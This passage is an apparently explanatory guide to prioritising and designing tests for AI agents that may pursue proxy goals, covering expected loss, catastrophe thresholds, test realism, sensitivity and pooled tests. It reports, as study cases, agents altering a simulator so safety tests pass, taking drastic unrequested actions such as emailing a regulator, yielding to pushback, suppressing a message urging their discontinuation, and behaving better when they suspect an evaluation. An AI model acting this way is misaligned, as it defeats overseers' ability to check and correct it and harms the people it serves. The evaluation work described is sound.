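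The estimated harm depends on the assumption that the agent is competent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If the agent acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted and could do little harm. But because protective shutdowns cause most outages, an agent that competently pursued a low number of outages could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger those shutdowns. It could then alter the simulator so that its code still passed the safety tests. This might cause a catastrophic blackout.

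### Shortfall in deployment

A simple measure of harm is the *shortfall* (also called regret), or how much less of the intended goal a policy achieves than the best policy would. When the coin was placed randomly, the CoinRun agent got it in about 59% of levels. If the best policy gets every coin, the agent's shortfall is about 41% of the available reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can produce a misgeneralizing policy when distinguishing levels are rare enough. In deployment, this policy loses more than C in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average shortfall is more than βC, where β is the share of deployment levels that are distinguishing. If β is 0.2 and C is 0.5, the policy loses more than 0.1 per level on average, on a scale where total reward runs from 0 to 1.

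This is a limit for one specially constructed policy, and a real agent that pursues the candidate might do less damage. But C is only the minimum that the policy loses in such a level, so the average loss may be much larger. For a ranking, an estimate of the average loss per distinguishing situation makes more sense than C. The ranking also needs a different scale, because the 0-to-1 scale caps the loss from a blackout at the same value as the loss from a missed piece of cheese.

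The theorem also assumes a fixed mix of deployment situations, but an agent can change that mix through its actions. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small world with monsters, where it could also pick up shields that destroyed any monster that ran into it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were around nearly the whole time, so shields were almost always worth having. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The agent's own skill created the situations that separated the two goals, so an estimate of β from short runs would have been far too low.

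### A frequent small loss and a rare large one

Suppose the complaints agent has two more candidates, with invented figures. "Keep replies short" parts from the intended goal in 30% of conversations and loses 1 unit each time, about the cost of one extra message from the customer. "Get the case marked as closed" parts from it in only 0.1% of conversations but loses 1,000 units, because the agent closes the case by deleting the customer's account. The expected losses per conversation are

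- short replies: 0.30 × 1 = 0.3
- closed cases: 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.0

so the rare failure does more than three times as much harm.

That order is sensitive to the estimated rate of the rare failure. If the true rate is a fifth of the estimate, or 0.02%, the expected loss is 0.2 and short replies become the worse candidate. If it is five times the estimate, the expected loss is 5.0. The order changes at 0.03%, and investigators can rarely tell from ordinary logs whether the true rate is above or below that. A sample of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of including no distinguishing case if the rate is 0.1%, and an 82% chance if it is 0.02%. Investigators would need about 10,000 conversations without a case to bring the 95% upper bound down to 0.03%. By contrast, a sample of 100 is enough to estimate the 30% rate to within about 9 percentage points.

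An error in the size of the loss has the same effect. If deleting an account really causes a loss of 200 units, the expected loss again falls to 0.2. It is safer to record a range of expected losses for each candidate than a single figure, and to treat two candidates as tied when their ranges overlap heavily.

### How long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it

Expected loss per run becomes total harm only after someone multiplies it by the number of runs before the agent is stopped:

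total harm = runs per day × distinguishing rate × loss per case × days until someone stops the agent.

If the complaints agent handles 2,000 conversations a day, short replies cause 600 units of harm a day and deleted accounts cause 2,000. Staff would probably notice a fault in almost a third of conversations quickly, say within two days, by which time short replies would have caused 1,200 units of harm. Two deleted accounts a day might go unnoticed for a month and cause 60,000 units. The average harm per conversation is about three times higher for deleted accounts, but the total harm before staff notice is fifty times higher. Severe harm can attract attention sooner, since people complain when their accounts disappear, though this helps less if their complaints go to the same agent.

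The loss per case should include only the damage nobody can repair, plus the cost of repairing the rest. Another experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how much repairability can matter. Their agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. It learned continuously, and nobody reset the world after a mistake. As it got better at chopping, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world, then earned almost nothing for a long time until it learned to leave some standing. In a variant where trees could not return once they were all gone, the agent made the same mistake, and no later learning could make up for it.

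For the complaints agent, the equivalent question is whether the company keeps backups. If staff can restore a deleted account, so that the loss is only 20 units, the expected loss falls from 1.0 to 0.02 per conversation. Checking for backups may take one phone call, while refining the estimate of the rate could require reading thousands of conversations.

### Why stronger optimization can make a close proxy harmful

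The loss per case also depends on how strongly the agent optimizes the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied this in a traffic simulator where an agent controlled a few of the cars. The designers wanted short journeys and used the average speed of all vehicles as the proxy. Higher average speed goes with shorter journeys as long as cars drive roughly as people do. An agent trained to maximize average speed used its cars to block the ramps onto the motorway, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while the cars on the ramps did not move at all.

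The same pattern appeared in other simulations. In each, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under a sensible baseline policy, but the correlation broke down once an agent optimized the proxy. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

| Simulation | Baseline behaviour | Agent trained on the proxy | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
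| pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| insulin for diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much protection a correlation gives. Let r be the correlation under baseline behaviour, G the agent's gain in proxy reward, and D the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the agent's situations and actions have moved from the baseline. Measured in baseline standard deviations, the change in true reward is at least

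(1 / r) × (G − √((1 − r²) × D)).

With a correlation of 0.9 (the figures here are invented), an agent that has moved only a little (D = 1, G = 0.8) must have improved the true reward by at least 0.40. With the same correlation, an agent that has moved a long way (D = 100, G = 3) may have lowered it by as much as 1.51. A close match in ordinary logs therefore gives little protection against an agent that can reach unusual situations.

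One reason is that an agent takes resources from whatever its goal leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the four. Because people's attention is limited, the squares of the four quantities can total at most 100. The system optimizes only revenue and engagement.

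Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6 (the starting values are invented). As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. Someone who checked the system during this period would see the total improving. If the system continues until diversity and well-being are at zero, revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each and the total drops to 14.1.

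The loss in this example stops at a floor of zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such a loss can exceed any given amount if a neglected quantity can fall far enough, provided that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. They also show that people can keep an agent beneficial by revising its objective at regular intervals. The main conditions are that the agent doesn't waste resources and that it changes the world slowly compared with how often people step in. This is another reason to estimate how long a failure would go unnoticed.

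A goal that includes everything that matters can still cause similar trouble if it gives some things too much weight. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If it gives meals too much weight, its best plan may be to sacrifice satisfaction completely. They were responding partly to Neth, who argued that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had considered too narrow a range of proxies.

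They also give an example in which the proxy is wrong about only one outcome. Two trains approach a junction with two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train turns), and 0 (both turn and crash). The agent gives the first three settings the same values as people do, but it values the crash at 1. Suppose the agent picks each setting with a probability proportional to e^(k × value), where k is its optimizing power. This gives the following results.

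| Optimizing power k | Chance of a crash | Average value to people | Average value if the agent had the right goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The harm from pursuing the wrong goal ranges from almost none at low power to the loss of nearly everything at high power. Twenty switches have about a million settings, and a proxy that was wrong about just one setting could have the same result. However, Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist. They expect the most natural proxies that match people's values this closely to be safe, and they do not estimate how often training would produce a dangerous one.

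Goals that began as useful means can go wrong in a related way. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent that reaches the final goal must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the agent values the means even slightly for its own sake, it gets more reward on average by staying at the means and never going on to the final goal. Similarly, an agent that now only collects a few spare keys might stop opening chests if it became better at planning.

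In most of this work the designers gave the agent the faulty goal as its reward, so training pushed the agent towards extremes. An agent that misgeneralized from a correct reward would have to find those extremes through its general skill, so the losses in the simulations may overstate the harm it would do. Marklund and colleagues add that most documented cases of agents exploiting a faulty reward have been benign, and they prove that under certain conditions a crude proxy can even bring some benefit if the agent optimizes it weakly enough. Investigators should treat losses seen in a weak agent as a minimum and estimate them again whenever a more capable model takes over the same job.

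### Places and objects compared with approval and scores

Candidate proxy goals differ in how much a more skilful agent could gain by pursuing them to extremes. An agent that tries to reach a place can gain little. More skill would only get the CoinRun agent to the end of the level faster, and the harm is roughly the value of the missed coin. An agent that collects objects can gain more, since it may continue until none are left, as the tree-chopping agent did, but the damage is usually easy to see.

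Approval, test scores and the reward signal are different because an agent can obtain them by deceiving whoever or whatever produces them. Shah and colleagues imagine an agent that writes computer code and pursues getting a human to click the "merge" button to accept it. At first the best way to get clicks is to write useful code, so the candidate and the intended goal almost always lead to the same behavior. A far more capable version breaks into other computers, steals money and bribes people to click. The researchers call the story implausible as written, but it shows why the distinguishing rate of an approval candidate can be close to zero for a weak agent and high for a strong one.

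The tomato simulation contains a small example of the same kind. The robot's proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered. The robot trained on this proxy watered fewer plants than the baseline.

Proxy goals like approval are also harder to notice, because an agent that pursues approval does better if people don't find out about its failures. An agent that pursues a place has no reason to hide its goal. The grid agent's changes to the simulator would have kept its test results clean while the risk of a blackout grew. An agent that pursues approval can therefore do more harm per case, and go longer before someone stops it, than one that pursues a place.

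However, an agent that pursues approval will respond to disapproval, so it may behave well wherever competent people check its work. An agent with a different goal may ignore disapproval, like the one that kept following its partner through the coloured spheres despite penalties it could observe. Pursuing a location can also cause harm, since a hospital robot that always returns to one spot could block an emergency exit. The type of proxy goal is useful for a first guess about harm, but the details of the deployment should override that guess.

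### Expected loss or a separate threshold

Expected loss, which is the rate multiplied by the loss, treats one loss of 1,000 units as equal to a thousand losses of 1 unit. This is reasonable for repairable damage, because a company that runs its agent millions of times bears the total and has no reason to care whether it came from a few large losses or many small ones. Expected loss also uses every estimate the investigators have made, and it changes only slightly when one of them changes slightly.

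The objection to ranking candidates by expected loss is that averaging over many runs makes sense only if the later runs take place. If the agent cuts down the last tree, good behaviour afterwards can't offset the loss. The candidates with the worst outcomes also tend to have the least certain rates, so the expected loss is least reliable where a mistake would be most serious. These problems support a separate threshold: if pursuing a candidate could cause irreversible damage beyond a certain severity, investigators test it early whatever its expected loss.

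Such a threshold needs a definition of severe damage, and shortfall cannot supply one, because a policy can fall short of the best and still do a lot of good. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two other reference points. The *baseline value* is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The *orthogonal value* is what they would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences. The degree of catastrophe is how far the agent brings the outcome down from the first towards the second:

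degree = (baseline value − agent's value) / (baseline value − orthogonal value).

A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the baseline, so its degree is close to 0. The researchers' example near 1 comes from the building game Minecraft. If a player has spent a long time building a city, an orthogonal outcome might replace the city with randomly placed blocks or nothing but air. This is still better than the worst case, in which a malicious agent builds whatever the player most detests.

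They also calculate the two values for a simple grid world where no policy can score above 10. The baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that scored 8.5 would have a shortfall of up to 1.5, yet people would be better off with it than without it. An agent that scored 3.9 would leave people with half of what they would have without it. The reference point also affects what a test is worth. Developers who can fix an agent that fails may recover the whole shortfall, but those who can only withdraw it recover just the part below the baseline, which is zero for the agent that scored 8.5.

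The definition understates rare disasters because it applies to the average over all outcomes. Suppose an agent normally matches the baseline of 7.8 but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing the value down to 0. Its average is about 7.79, and its degree of catastrophe is only 0.001. To use the scale as a threshold, investigators would have to apply it to the outcome in the distinguishing situation alone, where the degree is 1, and judge separately whether anyone could reverse the damage. Nobody can calculate the orthogonal value of a real company or city, so in practice investigators would have to estimate roughly what share of the things people have built up would be lost.

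Investigators who use a threshold must decide how likely the damage has to be. If it only had to be possible, nearly every candidate might qualify, because Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world some catastrophic proxies pass even an arbitrarily strict test of closeness. If investigators require a minimum probability, they must again estimate how often rare events happen. They could also spend all their effort on rare disasters while an everyday failure causes 600 units of damage a day. Philosophers have not settled how much weight to give a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

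A workable compromise is to rank repairable harm by expected loss and keep a short separate list for irreversible harm. The expected loss later enters the priority ratio, along with the probability of pursuit and the cost of the test. A candidate would go on the separate list only if investigators can describe a specific route to the damage using permissions the agent has. It would qualify if the agent could erase the whole customer database and its backups, even if nobody could say whether the chance was one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, but not if the agent could only delete one account at a time, with backups. The company could also remove the permission to erase the database and backups, which would probably cost less than any test.

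## Estimating the cost and realism of the test

If withdrawing a permission doesn't remove the danger, investigators need a decorrelation test. In a maze game, they can build one by changing the cheese's coordinates. For the complaints agent, they have to invent customers who would stop writing even though nobody had solved their problem, then establish what the agent did for each one. This can take weeks and still mislead, because an agent may treat an invented customer differently from a real one. Investigators therefore need to estimate, for each candidate, how much work its test would take and the test's *sensitivity*, which is the probability that the test detects the candidate goal if the agent pursues it.

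### What a test uses up

Investigators usually have to edit the environment or the prompts for a test and judge what happened, and sometimes they also have to retrain the agent. This takes computing time and staff time. The table compares an easy test with a hard one, using rough judgements rather than measurements.

| Cost | Moving the cheese in a maze | Separating a customer's approval from the customer's benefit |
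|---|---|---|
| editing | one coordinate | dozens of believable cases in which the welcome answer is the wrong one |
| judging | the program records where the mouse went | a specialist decides which outcome served the customer |
| computing | short episodes | long conversations with a simulated customer |
| staff time | minutes or hours | days or weeks |
| retraining | affordable for a small network | often out of reach for a large model |

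Approval is hard to separate from benefit because good service usually produces both. Suppose a customer wants to cancel an insurance policy that would soon pay for her repair. Agreeing would please her, even though she would be better off keeping the policy. Someone who knows insurance has to write such cases and decide the right outcome in each. A satisfaction rating can't measure success here because it records approval, the suspected proxy goal being tested.

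Two tests can differ most in how much judging they need. Brown and Young's 298 agents played about 8.2 million test episodes, and the program recorded which object the agent reached, so nobody had to judge them. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 language models in simulated office tasks, such as sorting email, and needed other language models to judge them. Each judge looked for one specific act, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the model. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with their own on sample runs and rewrote the judges' instructions until errors were rare.

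Even rare errors by the judge add work, because a person has to read each false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of runs (an invented figure), 300 runs with a faultless agent produce about six false alarms.

### How many runs are enough

If the agent pursues the candidate goal in none of 300 distinguishing runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%, by the same rule as for training episodes (3 divided by the number of runs). Only distinguishing runs count towards the 300. If solving the problem is also the quickest way to silence the customer in 40% of the simulated conversations, investigators need 500 conversations to get 300 useful ones.

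Whether a bound of 1% is low enough depends on the harm. In the invented example of deleted accounts, two distinguishing conversations came up each day, so an agent that deleted the account in 1% of them would do so about once every 50 days, which the company might still find unacceptable.

Exposing a strong tendency takes far fewer runs. An agent that pursues the candidate in 30% of distinguishing runs has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs, so it makes sense to run ten first and read them closely. If the agent pursues the candidate in four of them, the other 290 would add little to the decision.

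Repeating the same scenario is worth less than it seems. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 repeats of each of ten scenarios, and ρ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (identical). The runs are then worth about

300 / (1 + 29ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, that is only 44, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 7%.

More runs are also needed if an agent with the right goal sometimes appears to fail. Suppose customers fall silent with their problem unsolved in 5% of ordinary runs for reasons unrelated to the agent's goal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10% at the usual 5% significance level, investigators need about 430 runs with the edit and 430 without it.

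### When an unrealistic situation spoils the answer

More runs don't help if the test situation distorts the agent's behaviour. This can happen in at least four ways, each with a telltale sign and a control run that checks for it.

| Problem | Sign | Control run |
|---|---|---|
| the agent loses competence | it achieves neither the goal nor the candidate | make the same edit, but leave goal and candidate together |
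| the edit adds a new cue | behaviour shifts with details that should not matter | make an equally conspicuous edit that separates nothing |
| the situation never occurs in deployment | nobody can find a similar case in the logs | replay a real case with one detail changed |
| the model suspects a test | it mentions tests, or can tell the test from real use | tell it that this is a test, and compare |

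A loss of competence is the easiest of these to spot if investigators record it separately. Brown and Young stopped each episode after 200 steps and separately counted the runs in which the agent had reached neither object. If they had counted only which object the agent reached, an agent that usually got lost could have seemed to have a firm preference because of the few runs it finished. For the complaints agent, the control would use the same simulated ticket system with customers who fall silent only when someone solves their problem. If the agent can't help these customers either, its failures elsewhere aren't evidence about its goal.

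New cues are harder to rule out, because almost any edit changes more than the feature it targets. A message that separates silence from a solved problem may also be ruder or longer than the usual ones. Järviniemi and colleagues measured this kind of influence. Six of the factors they varied concerned the model's strategic position, such as a threat to replace it or a conflict between its goal and people's wishes. The other six did not, and included the date, the amount of filler text and the general instructions. The two groups explained the models' unsanctioned behaviour about equally well. Explicit instructions not to misbehave, or to act independently, had some of the largest effects, so the result doesn't show that the date matters as much as a threat. But it does show that one added sentence of instruction can alter a test's outcome as much as the feature under study.

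Testing an agent in situations that never occur in deployment can make it look worse or better than it is. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, studied audits with Petri, a tool in which one language model simulates the user and environment for another. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 scored badly largely because it took drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when a scenario combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human within reach. The more realistic audits never combined all three, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead.

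Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed in the opposite direction. It refused when the harm in an audit was explicit, but often went along when a plausible superior had made the harm part of routine work. Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 also tended to give way after a sympathetic user pushed back once. A crude test of whether an agent pursues approval might miss this behavior.

Replaying a real case with one change avoids much of the problem, but it requires permission to use the records and a case that already nearly separates the candidate proxy from the intended goal. For rare disasters, such a case may not exist.

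### When the model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and reported the results in December 2026. In one test, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was in an evaluation, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The model may not have believed it was being evaluated in all of those runs, and the rate may differ in other tests.

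Still, looking only at the runs without suspicion is a weak remedy when the rate is 96%, because 300 runs would include only about 12 of them. If the agent behaved well in all 12, the upper bound on its rate of pursuing the candidate would be 22%, compared with 1% for the full set. Those 12 runs would probably also differ from the rest in other ways, since something about them kept the agent from becoming suspicious.

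Whether an unrealistic test makes a model's behaviour look better or worse depends on what the model believes about the situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes between recognising that a setting is simulated and recognising a test of alignment. A model that thinks nothing real is at stake may misbehave more than it would in deployment, while one that recognises an alignment test may misbehave less. In a majority of samples, most of the models in that investigation considered whether the internet services they had reached were simulated, and they often argued both ways within the same run. A bad result therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent would behave at least as badly in deployment.

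A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is less evidence about that. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how large the change was, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

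A control run can supply part of that estimate. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one added line in one environment.

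A large drop like this shows that the model's behaviour depends on whether it expects a test. If nothing changes, the model may behave the same whether or not it expects a test, or it may have suspected one all along, and the control cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also alter its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which doing so reduced a model's test-aware behaviour and moved its answers closer to those in deployment. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

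Counting such mentions gives only a lower bound on suspicion, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. To get something closer to an upper bound, Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the model a record of an audit and a record of real use and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 10% of the time, and Opus 4.8 chose it 2%.

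They then used more computing time to make the audits more realistic. For each step of an audit, the simulator drafted four versions and revised each one twice using criticism from a copy of the model under test, and that copy picked the most lifelike version. The rates rose to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and 7% for Opus 4.8, still far from 50%. This took about as much extra computing as letting the simulator run for 235 turns instead of 30. In coding tasks, running the model inside the same software that customers use, such as Claude Code, raised the rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but for Opus 4.8 only from 2% to 3%.

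Making the audits more realistic also pulled them away from their purpose. Only about 9% of GPT-5.5's critical comments took the aim of the audit into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. In a decorrelation test, similar drift could make the candidate and the goal correlate again, so investigators would have to recheck which runs distinguish between the two after making them more realistic.

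*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks for which probably nobody uses such models yet, so a well-informed model could find the task itself suspicious, however realistic the details.

### Why one shifted test may not speak for another

An agent that passes a competent, realistic test without suspecting it is a test has passed in one kind of distinguishing situation, and there may be many others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined how far such a pass carries over to other situations in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They trained models from two open language model families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then measured their accuracy on seven datasets from other sources.

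The 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, trained on the SNLI dataset, was right 86.0% of the time on one new dataset, MNLI, but only 49.7% of the time on another, PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. Someone who had tested it only on MNLI would have concluded that it had learned the task. Every model did badly on at least one dataset, though each dataset had at least one model that did well on it.

Such averages could simply mean that some collections are harder. Boglioni and colleagues therefore tracked each model through training and checked whether its scores on two new collections rose and fell together, after controlling for its score on the original collection. They found no general pattern. Scores on the same two collections could be strongly linked in one model and move in opposite directions in another.

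The experiment covers a single language task and models trained on at most 128 examples, and it measures accuracy, not goals. It is still a good reason to divide a budget of 300 runs among several kinds of situation. If the investigators did 100 runs in each of three kinds and saw no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3% for each kind, which is weaker than the 1% bound from doing all 300 in one kind. But they would learn something about three ways the candidate proxy can diverge from the intended goal.

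### Expressing the doubts as sensitivity

All of these doubts can go into one number. Pursuit of the candidate comes to light only if several things go right in turn, and the test's sensitivity is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have gone right. For the test of whether the complaints agent pursues silence, invented estimates might be:

- 0.95 that the agent can cope with the simulated ticket system
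- 0.8 that the cases are of a kind in which it would pursue silence
- 0.7 that suspicion of a test does not make it behave better
- 0.95 that there are enough runs, and the judge is good enough, to reveal the behaviour.

Multiplying these estimates gives a sensitivity of about 0.5. Listing them separately also helps to decide where to spend more. Perfect judging and unlimited runs would raise the sensitivity only to 0.53, while halving the doubt about suspicion, which moves that estimate from 0.7 to 0.85, would raise it to 0.61.

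The sensitivity determines what a pass is worth. Before the test, the probability that the agent pursues silence was 36%. If the agent passes, and the test never raises a false alarm, the probability becomes

0.36 × (1 − 0.5) / (0.36 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.64) = 0.22.

With a sensitivity of 0.9, the same pass would have lowered it to 5%. AISI was similarly cautious about its finding that two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research. It wrote that it could not rule out an effect of test awareness and had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

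Failing the test is not conclusive either, since a new cue or a loss of competence can make a faithful agent fail. If that happens in 10% of tests, a failure raises the probability that the agent has the suspected proxy goal from 36% to 74%.

The way investigators build a test can add false alarms. In the first versions of their scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared. They warn that this can lead to a circular argument. Suppose investigators try ten versions of a scenario with 50 runs each, and the agent misbehaves in 2% of runs in every version, whether or not the candidate is present. There is a 56% chance that at least one version shows three or more cases, a rate of at least 6%. If the investigators keep that version, remove the candidate and see the rate fall back to about 2%, they will wrongly conclude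 that the candidate caused the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by trying out each change on random combinations of conditions and on randomly chosen models. Repeating the comparison with fresh runs once the scenario is final also reduces the risk.

Investigators can also measure sensitivity instead of guessing it, by running the test on agents known to pursue the candidate goal. They might write 20 different prompts that tell a copy of the complaints agent to aim for silence, then count how many of the resulting agents the test exposes. If it exposes 16, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 94%. This estimate is probably too high, because a prompted agent may be clumsier than one that learned the goal in training.

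### Making the agent pay for a detour

A test that offers a choice between two things reveals only which one the agent prefers. An agent may pursue several proxies, and the weaker ones would stay hidden. A detour test can reveal them. Investigators place the candidate off the direct route to something else the agent wants, so that the agent has to give something up to reach it. If the agent makes the detour, it must value the candidate to some degree.

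The length of the detour roughly measures that value. In Brown and Young's training mazes, the agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. In a maze with the same rewards and penalties, an agent that walked six extra steps to touch a useless object on its way to the goal would give up 0.6 points. If it accepts most detours of up to six steps and refuses most longer ones, the object is worth roughly 0.6 points to it, or a little over half as much as the goal.

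To compare two candidate goals, such as a key and a corner of the maze, investigators put them on opposite sides of the agent and bring each closer in turn. An agent that goes for whichever is closer values both. If the agent ignores the key even when it is one step away, it probably doesn't pursue keys, at least in mazes of that kind.

The test also needs controls for other explanations. The agent may simply move towards anything nearby, so some runs should replace the candidate with a neutral object. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied may have responded to straight-line distance as well as to the length of the walk, so it is better to lengthen the walk by moving walls and leave the object where it is.

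The same design works without a map. For the complaints agent, investigators could vary the number of steps needed to solve the problem properly, from one to five to twenty, while always offering an evasive answer that silences the customer at once. An agent that solves the problem in one step but turns evasive at twenty may value both solving the problem and silencing the customer, or it may just avoid long tasks. To find out which, investigators could add customers whom only the real solution can silence. If the agent completes the twenty steps for them, it isn't avoiding the task just because it is long.

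### Testing several candidates at once

Many candidates on a long list are unlikely, so testing each one separately wastes effort. A *pooled test* separates several of them from the intended goal in the same situation. In a maze, investigators could put the cheese away from the corner, away from the dish and on the opposite side from the keys. If the mouse still goes straight to the cheese, it has passed the test for all three candidates. If it doesn't, investigators test them one at a time.

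Laboratories use the same arithmetic when they mix blood samples to look for a rare disease. If the agent pursues each of n candidates with probability p, independently of the others, it passes the pooled test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Otherwise n further tests follow, so the average number of tests is

1 + n × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

If five candidates each have a 5% chance of being real, the chance that a pooled test of all five passes is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Each candidate needs its own test only if the pooled test fails, so the average is 1 + 5 × 0.23, or about 2.1 tests instead of 5. Five is the best group size at 5%. At 10% each, the average for a group of five rises to 3.0, and above about 27%, pooling takes more tests on average than testing each candidate separately. The complaints agent's suspected pursuit of silence, at 36%, should therefore have its own test.

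The formula assumes that the candidates are independent and that every test is reliable. The independence assumption matters little. If the agent always pursues either all five candidates or none, the average falls to 1.25 tests, and if it never pursues more than one, the average is 2.25.

Reliability matters much more, because a pooled test changes more of the situation at once. The agent is more likely to get confused and to encounter new cues, and the situation will resemble deployment less. A language model may also be more likely to recognize a conversation as a test if it contains five coincidences instead of one. The next table adds invented figures for these problems to the example and gives costs as multiples of the cost of a single test.

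| Assumption about the pooled test | Average cost |
|---|---|
| reliable, and no more expensive than a single test | 2.1 |
| a faithful agent fails it half the time | 4.1 |
| a faithful agent fails it half the time, and it costs 2.5 times as much as a single test | 5.6 |

In the last row, testing the five candidates separately would have cost less. The average cost also doesn't reflect the harm from a loss of sensitivity. If the pooled test exposes only half of the agents that pursue one of the candidates, the average cost falls because fewer follow-up tests are run, but the other half of those agents go undetected.

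Candidates can also hide one another. If one proxy draws the agent to the left and another to the right, the agent may hesitate or end up on the direct path to the goal by accident. It helps to choose candidates that lead to visibly different behaviour and don't cancel out. Then, if a mouse goes to the keys, the investigators know which candidate to test next and may not need all of the follow-up tests.

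The design that Järviniemi and colleagues used is a compromise between pooled and separate tests. They set each of their 12 factors at random in every run, independently of the others, so that every run carried some information about all 12. A logistic regression then estimated the effect of each factor from

odds of unsanctioned behaviour = e^(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂),

where b is the starting level for that model and scenario, and each c is the effect of one factor's setting in that run. If c is 0.69, the setting doubles the odds, which would take a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%. For five suspected proxies, investigators could decide by coin toss in each run whether each one separates from the goal. The average run would then separate two or three of them instead of all five, and the situation would stay closer to normal.

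This takes many runs. The 600,000 samples cover 23 models in 11 scenarios, or about 2,400 per combination. The formula also assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the other factors. An agent that pursues the corner only when the cheese is far away would violate this assumption, and the regression could then show a weak average effect for a candidate that the agent pursues strongly in some situations.

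## Combining the estimates into an order of testing

Investigators now have four numbers for each candidate: the probability that the agent pursues it, the harm if it does, and the sensitivity and cost of the test. How to combine them depends on the purpose of the tests, which can change the order greatly. If the agent has already failed and investigators want the cause, harm is irrelevant, because the failure is the same whichever feature explains it. If they want to prevent as much damage as possible, harm matters as much as probability.

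### Finding the cause of a known failure

Suppose a delivery robot keeps leaving parcels in the wrong place. Exactly one feature is responsible, and testing a feature shows for certain whether it is the one. The developers test features one at a time until they find it. Their expected cost is lowest if they divide each feature's probability of being responsible by the cost of testing it, then test the features in order from the highest result to the lowest.

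To prove this, take any order and look at two neighbouring tests, A and then B. If feature A is responsible, testing A first saves the cost of B. If feature B is responsible, testing B first would have saved the cost of A. In all other cases the developers pay for both tests or for neither, so swapping the two makes no difference. A swap also leaves the cost of every other test unchanged. Testing A first is therefore cheaper on average if

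p(A) × c(B) > p(B) × c(A), which is the same as p(A) / c(A) > p(B) / c(B),

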